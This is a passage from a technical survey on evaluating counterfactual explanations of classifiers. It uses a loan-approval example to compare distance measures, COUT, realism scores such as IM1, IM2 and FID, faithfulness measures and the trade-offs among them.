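For text, the usual replacement is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage into another. Counted in words, changing "the film was dull" to "the film was gripping" takes one edit, and so does changing it to "the film was boring". Only the first change reverses the meaning, so edit distance measures how much a reader has to compare but is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. For graphs, DFKI lists a count of the links that appear in only one of the two graphs.

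A counterfactual can also be a sequence of actions. Suppose a person saved twice and then borrowed, and the counterfactual is to borrow first and then save twice. Comparing the sequences position by position gives two differences out of three. A matched distance instead pairs each action in one sequence with a similar action in the other, choosing the pairs that minimize the total difference, and adds a penalty for any unpaired action. Here every action has an exact match, so the distance is zero. That is too low if borrowing first means paying more interest, so the distance also needs a penalty for moving an action in time.

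### Adding the changes one at a time

A distance compares only the start and the end, so it can't show which changes the prediction depended on. In candidate D, raising income to 6 already secures approval with the debt still at 2, and the reduction in debt is unnecessary. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, introduced the counterfactual transition score, or COUT, which tracks the prediction while the changes go in gradually. For an image it works like this:

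1. Compute how much each pixel changed, and rescale these values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least changed.
3. Copy pixels from the counterfactual into the original in that order, in $T$ batches.
4. Before the first batch and after each one, record the model's output for the original class $c$ and the target class $c'$.
5. Compute the area under each of the two curves, and subtract the first from the second.

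If $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ batches and $f_k$ is the model's output for class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{AUPC}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{f_k(x^{(t)})+f_k(x^{(t+1)})}{2},\qquad \mathrm{COUT}=\mathrm{AUPC}_{c'}-\mathrm{AUPC}_{c}$$

with both areas averaged over all the test images. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the prediction flips early.

The loan candidates show what this rewards. Treat each feature as a batch, and let the output be 1 for the lender's decision and 0 for the alternative:

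| Candidate | Approved after 0, 1 and 2 steps | COUT |
|---|---|---|
| A | no, no, no | −1 |
| B | no, no, yes | −0.5 |
| C | no, yes, yes | 0.5 |
| D | no, yes, yes | 0.5 |

B scores badly because it needs both its changes. D ties with C, although it changes more features and moves much further. Khorram and Li present COUT as a joint measure of validity and sparsity, but the score depends on how few of the changes would have been enough to change the prediction, and unnecessary changes don't lower it.

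Khorram and Li compared their own method with three others and with an ordinary adversarial attack. On handwritten digits, the results were:

| Method | Validity | Mean L1 per pixel | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorram and Li's method | 99.9% | 0.072 | 0.948 |
| ExplainGAN | 99.7% | 0.074 | 0.927 |
| Contrastive Explanation Method | 46.9% | 0.016 | −0.253 |
| Counterfactual Visual Explanations | 23.1% | 0.055 | −0.557 |
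| Adversarial attack | 99.8% | 0.229 | 0.471 |

The two methods with the smallest distances usually failed to reach the target class, so their proximity has little value. The attack had the largest L1 distance. Attacks of this type usually cap the change to any single pixel, but small changes to hundreds of pixels add up, so whether an adversarial example counts as "close" depends on the distance formula. COUT ranked the attack well above two methods intended to produce explanations, so it is not a safeguard against adversarial examples, although it did rank the attack below the two methods with the most realistic images.

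*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) still uses COUT, but COUT can't replace a distance measure. In the smile comparison by Farid and colleagues, of the methods scored on both measures, the one with the lowest face similarity (0.673) had the highest COUT (0.650). When they turned zebras into sorrel horses, one version of their own method flipped 88% of the predictions but had a slightly negative COUT. This is probably because the classifier still classifies a horse with half its stripes as a zebra, so the prediction flips late. Such half-finished images also resemble nothing in the training data, so the classifier's outputs for them may be erratic.

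Saifullah and colleagues use a similar idea to remove unnecessary changes. Their program takes a finished counterfactual and restores one patch at a time to its original state. If the document stays in the target class and the model's confidence doesn't fall too far, the patch stays restored. Otherwise, the program divides it into smaller patches and tries again. For one classifier of business documents, this cut the L1 distance by nearly three-quarters, from 6,723 to 1,792, with no loss of validity, though average confidence fell from 97.6% to 89.6%.

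L2 fell much less, from 39.3 to 21.3, because of how the two distances are calculated. If a program restores some pixels completely and leaves the others alone, L1 shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of changed pixels, and L2 shrinks only by the square root of that factor. L1 fell by a factor of 3.75, whose square root is 1.94, close to the factor of 1.85 by which L2 fell.

### Distance and effort

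Every loan score so far treats €10,000 less debt and €10,000 more income as equally easy. Paying off the debt may be far harder for someone with no money left at the end of the month. Geometric distance measures how far apart two points are in the data, but an applicant wants to know how much work it takes to get from one to the other.

The most direct response is to replace distance with a cost function, which weights each feature by how hard it is to change. If a unit of income has weight $c_1$ and a unit of debt reduction has weight $c_2$, the total is $c_1+c_2$ for B and $2c_1$ for C. B is the better advice exactly when reducing debt is easier than raising income. The weights are hard to determine because they differ between people and rarely stay constant, since a second raise is usually harder to get than the first.

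Scaling by the MAD makes a change of a given size count for less when the feature varies a lot across the dataset. But how much a feature varies between people is poor evidence of how much one person can change it. Ages vary widely in a typical customer database, for example, but nobody can become ten years younger.

Immutable features need a stricter rule, and *Fair Recourse for All* checks actionability against a list of permitted features. All changes to features on the list count as equally possible, whether they involve opening a savings account or earning a university degree. The paper warns that recourse becomes unfair if the smallest change for members of one group involves a feature that is disproportionately hard to change, such as educational background. Yet its method chooses among each person's options by the lowest Gower distance, which has no term for difficulty.

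Neither L1 nor L0 accounts for features that affect one another. In Karimi and colleagues' example, an applicant gets a $10,000 raise and saves $3,000 of it. L1 measures this as $13,000 of change and L0 as two changed features, though the applicant did only one thing. A causal model makes it possible to count only the action and not its consequences. The total is then $10,000, compared with $25,000 for the counterfactual that changes only the salary. L0 would rank the salary-only counterfactual as the smaller change because it alters one feature instead of two.

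A wrong causal model would give a wrong estimate of how hard the advice is to follow, though. Mahalanobis distance, another option in DFKI's catalogue, needs only the correlations in the data. Suppose income and debt have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.05, while raising income and lowering debt by the same amounts gives 3.16. (Ordinary L2 on the standardised features gives 1.41 for both.) The distance is therefore smaller for changes that follow the usual pattern. But a correlation doesn't show which feature affects the other. People with high incomes may owe more because banks lend to them more readily, and in that case taking on debt would not raise an applicant's income, however small the distance.

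## Measuring whether the example is realistic

Candidate D has the worst distance scores, but it is the only candidate that matches a customer the lender has already approved, which counts in its favor on realism scores. Nobody knows the true distribution of real data, so each realism score relies on a substitute that can be computed, and recent papers use different ones. Furman and colleagues use the likelihood from a fitted density model, *CONFEX* uses an outlier detector, *Fair Recourse for All* uses a neural network's reconstruction error, and *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the average distance to the nearest training examples.

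Evaluators also have to choose which real data to compare a counterfactual with. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space may push the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly close to houses in general, but it doesn't resemble those worth over £500,000, which tend to be larger. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore want a counterfactual to be close to real examples of the target class.

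### Distance to real examples

The simplest score is the distance from the counterfactual $x'$ to the nearest member of $X^{y'}$, the set of real examples in the target class:

$$d_{\text{near}}(x')=\min_{x_i\in X^{y'}} d(x',x_i)$$

The approved customers in the loan example have incomes and debts of (6, 1.5), (6.5, 2) and (7, 1). With L1 as the distance, the valid candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Distance from the applicant | Distance to the nearest approved customer | Average distance to all three |
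|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 3.5 | 0 | 0.83 |

B and C tie on L1 proximity, but C scores better on realism. D gets a perfect realism score because it copies an existing record, as would every counterfactual from a method that returns only real cases. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets. One of them, LUX, is such a method, and the paper treats its output as always plausible. But a real record may be an outlier or contain a typing error, and any counterfactual close to it will also score well.

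Averaging over several real examples reduces this risk. For this reason, *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) averages over a sample of the whole target class. That creates a different problem when the class has separate clusters. Suppose half the approved customers have an income of 2 and the other half an income of 10. An income of 6, which none of them has, is 4 away from their incomes on average. An income of 2, which half of them have, is also 4 away on average, so both get the same score.

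A raw distance is also hard to interpret, because 1.5 may be a large gap in one dataset and a small one in another. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, divide it by the distance between the nearest real example, $a_0$, and that example's own nearest neighbour in the class:

$$P(x')=\frac{d(x',a_0)}{\min_{x_i\neq a_0} d(a_0,x_i)}$$

Confusingly, they call this "proximity". The customer nearest to B and C is 1 away from the next approved customer, so the ratios are 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C, the same as the raw distances. Counting in thousands of euros would multiply the raw distances by ten but leave the ratios unchanged.

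Laugel and colleagues tried the ratio on measurements of iris flowers, using two features. For one flower, a method that looks for the closest flower of another class scored 0.82. A method that looks for the highest probability of the target class within a maximum distance scored 12.98. Over the whole test set, 86.7% of the second method's counterfactuals scored between 0 and 3, but others scored about 14, so its average would hide some very unrealistic explanations.

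The ratio is too lenient near outliers. If an approved millionaire is 20 away from the nearest other customer, a counterfactual 10 away from the millionaire scores 0.5, which is better than C. Two customers with identical records also cause a problem because they make the denominator zero.

The Local Outlier Factor, a standard way to detect outliers, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Laugel and colleagues note that their ratio corresponds to this factor computed with a single neighbour. *CONFEX* uses 20 neighbours, so one odd record matters less, and fits the detector separately for each target class. It then reduces the result to +1 for a consistent counterfactual and −1 for an implausible one. An average of 0.8 therefore means that 90% passed, but doesn't show whether the other 10% failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

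None of these distances depends on the model's predictions between the counterfactual and the real data. Laugel and colleagues check those predictions with a test they call connectedness. A counterfactual passes if a chain of short steps leads from it to a real example of the target class without the prediction changing on the way. It fails if it lies in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to the target class but that contains no training examples. In a second iris experiment, with a classifier set up to create such pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals failed. B, C and D would all pass, because the profiles the lender's rule approves form a single unbroken region. Connectedness can detect target-class predictions that are cut off from the real examples, but it doesn't show whether a profile is common.

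### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its training data, so it should do worse on inputs unlike that data. The reconstruction error of a counterfactual is

$$\lVert x'-AE(x')\rVert_2^2$$

where $AE(x')$ is the autoencoder's reproduction of it. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted records.

An autoencoder trained on every class cannot tell whether the counterfactual resembles the right one. Van Looveren and Klaise show a handwritten 5 that a search has changed until the classifier labels it 3. It still looks like a 5, and the autoencoder reproduces it as a clear 5. They proposed two scores that use class-specific autoencoders:

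$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_{y'}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_{y}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_{y'}(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

$AE_{y'}$ is an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $AE_y$ is one trained only on the original class, and $AE$ is one trained on all classes. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better for both metrics. IM1 is low if $AE_{y'}$ reproduces the counterfactual better than $AE_y$ does, and IM2 is low if $AE_{y'}$ and $AE$ produce similar images. The unconvincing 3 scores 1.81 on IM1 and 0.15 on IM2, while a more convincing change from 5 to 6 scores 1.04 and 0.12.

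Even the convincing 6 has an IM1 above 1, which means that the autoencoder for 5s reproduced it slightly better than the one for 6s. The average IM1 was also above 1 for all six search objectives in the digit experiment, in which Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals with each objective. The basic objective averaged 1.56. Adding a term that pulls the search towards typical examples of another class lowered this to 1.16, and the best of the six averaged 1.10. On breast-cancer data, the same kind of term lowered IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. IM1 seems more useful for ranking methods than for deciding whether a counterfactual has reached the target class.

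Hvilshøj and colleagues found cases in which each score misleads. They changed a handwritten 1 towards a 7 and towards a 0. The two results looked similarly realistic, but IM1 was twice as good for the 7. They suggest that the other image scored worse because it had more white pixels for the autoencoder to reconstruct incorrectly. An almost black image got a better IM2 score than a readable 8, and darkening images improved IM2 more generally. A method could therefore improve its IM2 score by removing information.

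IM2 also depends on how the evaluator scales the pixels. With pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, a method guided by typical examples scored 0.53 (multiplied by 100). With values from 0 to 1, the generative method scored a worse 1.47, although it clearly beat the other method when both used the same scale. The denominator probably explains much of the difference, since a black pixel adds 0.5 to it on the first scale and nothing on the second. On photographs of faces, IM1 was 0.98 for the gradient search and 1.03 for the generative method, so the less realistic images scored slightly better.

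### Likelihood under a fitted model

A density model estimates the distribution directly. Furman and colleagues use a Masked Autoregressive Flow, a neural network that splits the probability of a whole record into a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$\log \hat p(x')=\sum_{k}\log \hat p\bigl(x'_k\mid x'_1,\dots,x'_{k-1}\bigr)$$

For candidate B, the model would estimate how common an income of 4 is, and then how common a debt of 1 is among people with that income. This can detect values that are each common but never occur together. Higher estimates are better.

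Log-likelihoods mean little outside one dataset. Switching from units of €10,000 to single euros lowers the log-likelihood by about 9.2 for each feature, because the same probability is spread over 10,000 times as many units. The shift is the same for every candidate, so their ranking doesn't change, but averages from papers that scale their data differently can't be compared. A few very low scores can also dominate an average. If nine counterfactuals score −2 and one scores −100, the mean is −11.8.

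Likelihood also measures how common a profile is, which is not quite the same as whether it could exist. A surgeon with no debts may be rare among a bank's customers, but an explanation that describes one is still plausible.

### Scoring a whole set of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is the usual realism score for images. An image network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those numbers in two sets of pictures:

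$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\bigr)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. If each picture is described by a single number, the FID is the squared difference between the means of the real photographs and the counterfactuals, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If that number follows a bell curve in real photographs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a set of counterfactuals with half its values at −1 and half at +1 would get a perfect FID of zero despite having a very different distribution.

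Like classifier discrepancy, FID cannot score a single explanation and doesn't measure whether each counterfactual still resembles its original. Many evaluators compare the counterfactuals with the same images they were made from. Returning every image unchanged then gives a perfect score of zero, and tiny adversarial changes score close to zero. This may be why the gradient search scored better than the more realistic generative method on digits in the experiments by Hvilshøj and colleagues. Comparing with other real images of the target class would remove this advantage. FID values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same image network and layer.

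### A test against known likelihoods

To test whether a realism score tracks true likelihood, an evaluator needs data whose distribution is known. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) generated such data in *COUNTARFACTUALS*. Three of their datasets had two features each, and the others came from random Bayesian networks with 5, 10 or 20 features, some numerical and some categorical. They trained a model on 5,000 cases from each dataset and used five methods to generate counterfactuals for ten further cases. Because they had written the formulas that produced the data, they could calculate the true likelihood of every counterfactual.

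They compared two scores with the truth. One was the Gower distance to the nearest real example. The other was a density estimate from an adversarial random forest, which learns by trying to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. Each round produces more realistic synthetic records, until the forest can no longer tell the difference. The forest's trees divide the data into small regions, called leaves, within which the features are roughly independent, so the density is a weighted sum of simple products:

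$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{l:\,x\in X_l}\pi_l\prod_{j}\hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

Here $X_l$ is the region of leaf $l$, $\pi_l$ is the share of real data in it, and $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the density of feature $j$ there.

The median rank correlation with true likelihood was 0.84 for the forest and 0.69 for the nearest-neighbour distance, a statistically significant difference. If the two rankings were related as in a normal distribution, the forest would put about 82% of pairs in the right order and the distance about 75%. Distance to real data is therefore a usable but rough substitute for likelihood. It is rough partly because a counterfactual can be close to a single real example in an otherwise empty region.

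Dandl and colleagues were testing their own measure, and two of the five methods used that measure to search for counterfactuals. They also compared it with the nearest-neighbour distance in its weakest form, which uses one neighbour. The correlation test didn't cover outlier factors, IM1, IM2 or neural density models, so it doesn't show how those rank. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends relying less on distance, but would replace it with estimates of uncertainty.

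Dandl and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a counterfactual should always stay close to the data. If a different outcome requires a case unlike any in the data, an accurate explanation has to describe such a case.

### Realistic pictures that reveal little about the model

A counterfactual can look real and still explain the classifier poorly. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining a classifier from editing a photograph well. If a classifier relies on the background, a picture that reveals this is more useful than a better-looking one that doesn't. They add that searching only among realistic images does not rule out adversarial examples, because a classifier's output can fluctuate erratically among those images too. Their method first trains a smoother imitation of the classifier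 and uses it to guide the search, which stops only when the original classifier's prediction flips.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how much the classifier contributes to a convincing picture. They generated images with a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. To make a counterfactual, the method adds noise to a photograph and then removes it while steering towards the target class. It steers using the gradients of the classifier being explained, which indicate how to change the pixels to raise the target's probability. Ordinary classifiers have noisy gradients, so the method also uses a robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. It follows the robust classifier's gradients but keeps them within 30 degrees of those of the classifier being explained.

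As a control, Väth and colleagues "explained" a network with random weights and no training. It knows nothing about leopards or pizza, so a counterfactual for it should not turn a cheetah into a leopard. They used 300 photographs from six classes, gave each a similar target class, and asked other, trained classifiers whether the result belonged to it. The table gives the lowest and highest answers from those classifiers:

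| Classifier being explained | Validity | In the target class according to others | The same, without the helper | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% | 1.87 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% | 1.16 |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% | 1.18 |

Between 14% and 23% of the control's pictures moved to the target class, although the network being explained was untrained and could not have contributed anything meaningful. Väth and colleagues attribute these changes to the helper, because they almost disappeared when it was removed and the image generator stayed the same. The figures come from only one untrained network and varied a lot between the six classes, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 percentage points.

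The untrained control network's FID was close to AlexNet's and better than the robust classifier's, so FID didn't detect the problem. Validity did, because none of the pictures flipped the network's prediction. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding all pictures that fail this test, but that wouldn't solve the problem for trained classifiers. Without the helper model, ConvNeXt's validity fell only from 95% to 83%, but the share of its counterfactuals that other classifiers recognised fell to between 1% and 20%, so much of what made them recognisable had come from the helper.

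The robust classifier needed no help, and the other classifiers also assigned most of its counterfactuals to the target class. Its counterfactuals had a worse FID than ConvNeXt's because they changed the images more. Väth and colleagues attribute low agreement on the other classifiers' counterfactuals to the classifiers rather than the explanations. They argue that those classifiers rely on features that don't really define the class, so users should trust them less. A low oracle score may likewise reflect a problem with the classifier rather than the explanation.

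### Comparing with what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a classifier would label it a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked like a real 7. The third came from REVISE, which searches within the compressed space of a separately trained image generator. The classifier was highly confident that all three were 7s, so validity cannot be used to tell which one best reflects what the classifier has learned.

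They call a counterfactual plausible if it follows the real distribution of the target class, $p(x\mid y')$. They call it faithful if it follows $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution that the model itself has learned, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. To sample from the second distribution, they start with random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the model's raw score for the target class, adding a little noise at each step. The negative of that raw score is called the energy. With $\hat X_\theta$ as the resulting set of samples, the measure is

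$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x')=\frac{1}{|\hat X_\theta|}\sum_{x\in\hat X_\theta} d(x',x)$$

Their implausibility score has the same form, with real examples of the target class in place of the samples.

They also built a method, ECCCo, that searches for a counterfactual with low energy and low predictive uncertainty as well as a small distance from the original. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary. On California housing data, they compared ordinary neural networks with joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. Lower scores are better:

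| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE gave by far the most realistic counterfactuals but was only slightly more faithful than the method of Wachter and colleagues. ECCCo was the most faithful and the least realistic. For the joint energy models, ECCCo+ and REVISE did well on both realism and faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that faithful counterfactuals look realistic only if the model has learned what real data look like, and that a realistic explanation of any other model may mislead.

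The housing results fit that conclusion, but the results on digits are much weaker. For the simplest network, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 across all methods, and for a better network ECCCo and REVISE tied at 0.248. ECCCo also has an advantage on this score because it minimises the same energy that generates the score's samples. The sampling requires gradients, so it cannot be used on decision trees, a common choice for loan data.

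Energy is also a questionable measure of what an ordinary classifier has learned, because the classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its raw scores for the classes. Adding the same amount to every score at a given input changes the energy but not the prediction. Two lenders' models could therefore agree on every application and still have different "learned" distributions, so that the same counterfactual is faithful to one and not to the other. Ordinary training, unlike joint energy training, does little to constrain the added amount, so the faithfulness score is most convincing for jointly trained models, where realism and faithfulness already tend to agree.

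*Counterfactual Training* (2026) tries to change the model instead of the explanation. It generates counterfactuals during training with a method based on ECCCo and uses them as feedback to make the model's faithful counterfactuals more realistic. It keeps ECCCo's energy term but drops the predictive uncertainty term, which had contributed little to faithfulness in the housing results. It avoids methods like REVISE because their counterfactuals depend largely on the quality of a separate generator, so a model cannot learn much from them.

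## Why the criteria conflict

Candidate D is the most realistic of the four but requires a much larger change than B or C. A better search program would not remove this conflict, because it results from where the nearest valid counterfactual lies.

### Where the nearest counterfactual lies

Suppose a counterfactual lies well inside the region that the model approves. Moving it slightly towards the original input shortens the distance without losing approval, so it can't be the nearest valid point. That point must lie on the decision boundary, where the model's output switches. (If features take only whole numbers or categories, it may lie slightly past the boundary.)

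For a lender that approves when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, the shortest distances have simple formulas. If $w_k$ are the weights, $b$ is the threshold and $s$ is the applicant's current score, they are

$$L_2:\ \frac{b-s}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}\qquad\qquad L_1:\ \frac{b-s}{\max_k|w_k|}$$

In the loan example, the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, and the applicant's score is 2 below the threshold. The shortest L2 distance to the threshold is therefore 1.41, and only B is that close. The shortest L1 distance is 2, and B, C and every point on the line between them are that close.

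Real cases are often scarce at the boundary, because a classifier that separates two groups well usually puts its boundary in the gap between them. Suppose the scores of refused and approved applicants form two bell curves of equal width, with the boundary halfway between the two averages. If the averages are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the density of approved applicants at the boundary, as a share of its peak, is

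$$e^{-\Delta^2/8}$$

With $\Delta=6$ this is 1.1%. An applicant with the average refused score has to move three standard deviations to reach the boundary and six to reach the average approved score. Among approved applicants, the average approved score is 90 times as common as a score at the boundary.

A safety margin also adds distance. If the counterfactual must exceed the threshold by $m$, the gap in both formulas grows from $b-s$ to $b+m-s$. In the loan example, a margin of 1 (€10,000) raises the shortest L1 distance from 2 to 3 and the shortest L2 distance from 1.41 to 2.12.

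Moving a counterfactual deeper into the target class often makes it more realistic and gives it a larger safety margin. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) cites earlier work on why close or sparse counterfactuals may stop working when the model changes. They can land far from real data, where predictions are very uncertain and a model retrained on the same data may give a different prediction. But realism and a safety margin can also conflict. An applicant with an income of €500,000 and no debt would clear the lender's threshold by a huge margin but resemble none of its customers.

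### When the conflict disappears

The conflict between proximity and realism depends on data being sparse at the boundary. If the two bell curves are only two standard deviations apart, each curve's density at the boundary is 61% of its peak, so the nearest counterfactual is already fairly typical of the target class. A more distant counterfactual would be somewhat more realistic, but an evaluator who only wants a reasonably common profile has no reason to prefer it.

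Sometimes proximity and realism agree completely. Suppose all applicants' scores form a single bell curve and the lender approves the top 30%. The most common scores among approved applicants are then just above the threshold, so the smallest change that gets an applicant approved also produces the most realistic profile. The only reason to move further would be to leave a safety margin. With several features, though, proximity and realism agree only if the nearest point on the boundary also has a common combination of values.

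Whether the criteria conflict can depend on a few records. If the lender in the loan example had also approved a customer with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, B would match a real customer and still be one of the closest valid candidates. B would then be at least as good as C and D on both distance and realism, so choosing it would involve no trade-off between the two.

### The loan candidates on two criteria

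The table below gives the scores without that extra customer. The realism column gives the L1 distance to the nearest approved customer, so lower is better.

| Candidate | Approved | L1 from the applicant | L2 from the applicant | Features changed | Realism | Margin over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |
| B | yes | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
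| D | yes | 3.5 | 3.04 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

A Pareto front compares these candidates without weighting realism against distance. It excludes a candidate only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. With L1 distance, C is as close as B and more realistic, so B is excluded and the front consists of C and D. With L2, B is closest, followed by C and then D, but their order on realism is the reverse, so all three stay on the front.

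The choice of distance formula therefore determines whether B is a defensible explanation, before anyone weighs distance against realism. An evaluator might choose L1 because it is common, without meaning to rule out paying off some debt.

B's exclusion under L1 is also fragile because B and C are tied on distance. If debt reduction counted as even 1% easier than an equal rise in income, B would be closer than C and would return to the front. Scaling by the median absolute deviations assumed earlier strengthens B's exclusion, because it makes C closer than B as well as more realistic.

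A isn't valid, because the lender would refuse it, so it has to be left out. If A were included, it would eliminate B, which the lender would approve, because A is closer to the applicant under either distance and equally realistic. Treating validity as a further criterion would keep B on the front, but A would be on it too.

### NICE

NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, allows a fairly direct test of the trade-off, because its versions differ only in what they try to optimise. It works like this:

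1. Find the original input's nearest neighbour among the training examples that belong to the other class and that the model classifies correctly.
2. List the features on which the two differ.
3. Try copying each of these features, one at a time, from the neighbour into the original input, and keep the copy with the highest reward.
4. Stop if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise, repeat step 3 with the remaining features.

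The search always succeeds if such a neighbour exists, since copying every feature reproduces the neighbour itself. One version of NICE returns the neighbour unaltered. The sparsity version rewards the copy that moves the model's score furthest towards the other class, and the proximity version rewards the most movement per unit of distance. The realism version multiplies the movement by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. (As printed, that formula also gives a positive reward to a copy that moves the score the wrong way and raises the error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.)

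Suppose the neighbour in the loan example is the approved customer with an income of 6 and a debt of 1.5. The unoptimised version returns this customer, candidate D. Copying only the income gives a score of 4 and copying only the debt gives 1.5, so the sparsity version copies the income. It then stops, because the lender would approve an income of 6 with a debt of 2. This counterfactual changes one feature instead of two, and its L1 distance is 3 instead of 3.5. But it no longer matches a real customer, and the nearest one is 0.5 away.

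NICE could not have found C, because it copies whole values from the neighbour, and the neighbour doesn't have an income of 5. Copying keeps the search fast, but can make even the proximity version miss the closest counterfactual.

Brughmans and colleagues tested the four versions and six other algorithms on 40 two-class datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and used each algorithm to explain 200 predictions per model, producing 160,000 explanations. They found that realism traded off against proximity and sparsity. The proximity and sparsity versions often returned the same explanation. Every version starts from the same input, model and neighbour, so the differences between them come from the objective rather than the quality of the search. However, every candidate combines values from just two records, and a method free to choose any values might face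 a milder trade-off.

### Mapping the trade-off for single images

A multi-objective search can show how far each criterion has to give way, instead of optimising one at a time. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, did this for five image classifiers and one classifier of three-dimensional shapes. They altered each input with a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. They scored each result on three objectives:

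- Realism is how real the discriminator judges the new image to be, compared with the original.
- Change intensity is the L2 size of the change to the generator's settings, such as hair colour or smile.
- Adversarial power is how far the classifier's output moves.

For each classifier they picked one input at random. An evolutionary algorithm then tried 5,000 changes and kept the best trade-offs it found.

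For a photograph of a man and a classifier that labels faces as male or female, realism conflicted with both change intensity and adversarial power. Small changes that strongly affected the classifier generally looked unrealistic. Change intensity and adversarial power conflicted less with each other, since no large change left the classifier's output nearly the same. The images on the front that moved the prediction furthest had long blonde hair, while the more realistic ones tended to have glasses or a smile. A person shown only one image could therefore form a different idea of what the classifier relies on, depending on which image it was.

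The conflict was clearest with a 1,000-class classifier, when the goal was to turn an image of a fiddler crab into one of pyjamas. No image on the front both looked clearly realistic and had a large effect on the output. The more realistic images kept the crab's legs and took on the colours of pyjamas. This fits the geometric argument, because hardly any real photographs show anything halfway between a crab and pyjamas.

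An experiment on handwritten digits by Del Ser and colleagues showed how much realism depends on the reference data. Many of the counterfactuals for an image of a 4 were incomplete digits. When the researchers added a class of partly erased digits to the data and ran the search again, the results counted as realistic, although they didn't look like digits. Changing the data had reduced the conflict between the criteria without making the explanations easier to recognise.

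A Pareto front always looks like a trade-off, because the search discards any candidate that another beats on every objective. If the objectives didn't conflict at all, the front would be a single point, so evidence of conflict has to come from how far the front extends. Del Ser and colleagues reasonably conclude that some of the objectives may not conflict on some datasets. However, their study uses one input per classifier and doesn't summarize the fronts across inputs, so it shows that conflicts can occur but not how common or severe they are. Its fronts can also contain images that don't flip the prediction, including the unaltered original, because no image can have a change intensity below zero.

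### Changing the model

So far we have assumed a fixed model, and therefore a fixed decision boundary. *Counterfactual Training* changes the boundary by training the model to treat real examples as more typical of the target class than the counterfactuals a search generates during training, until the two become hard to tell apart. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals from the same search to train the model to resist adversarial examples.

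*Counterfactual Training* compares the resulting networks with ordinary ones on nine datasets. It measures unrealism as the average distance to real examples of the target class, and cost as the L1 distance from the original input. The table's cost and validity figures are for searches that hold certain features, such as age, fixed. A negative figure means unrealism or cost rose, and "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

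| Dataset | Fall in unrealism | Fall in cost | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | 26% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Circles (synthetic) | 59% | 43% | 48% | 71% |
| Moons (synthetic) | 20% | 5% | 98% | 100% |
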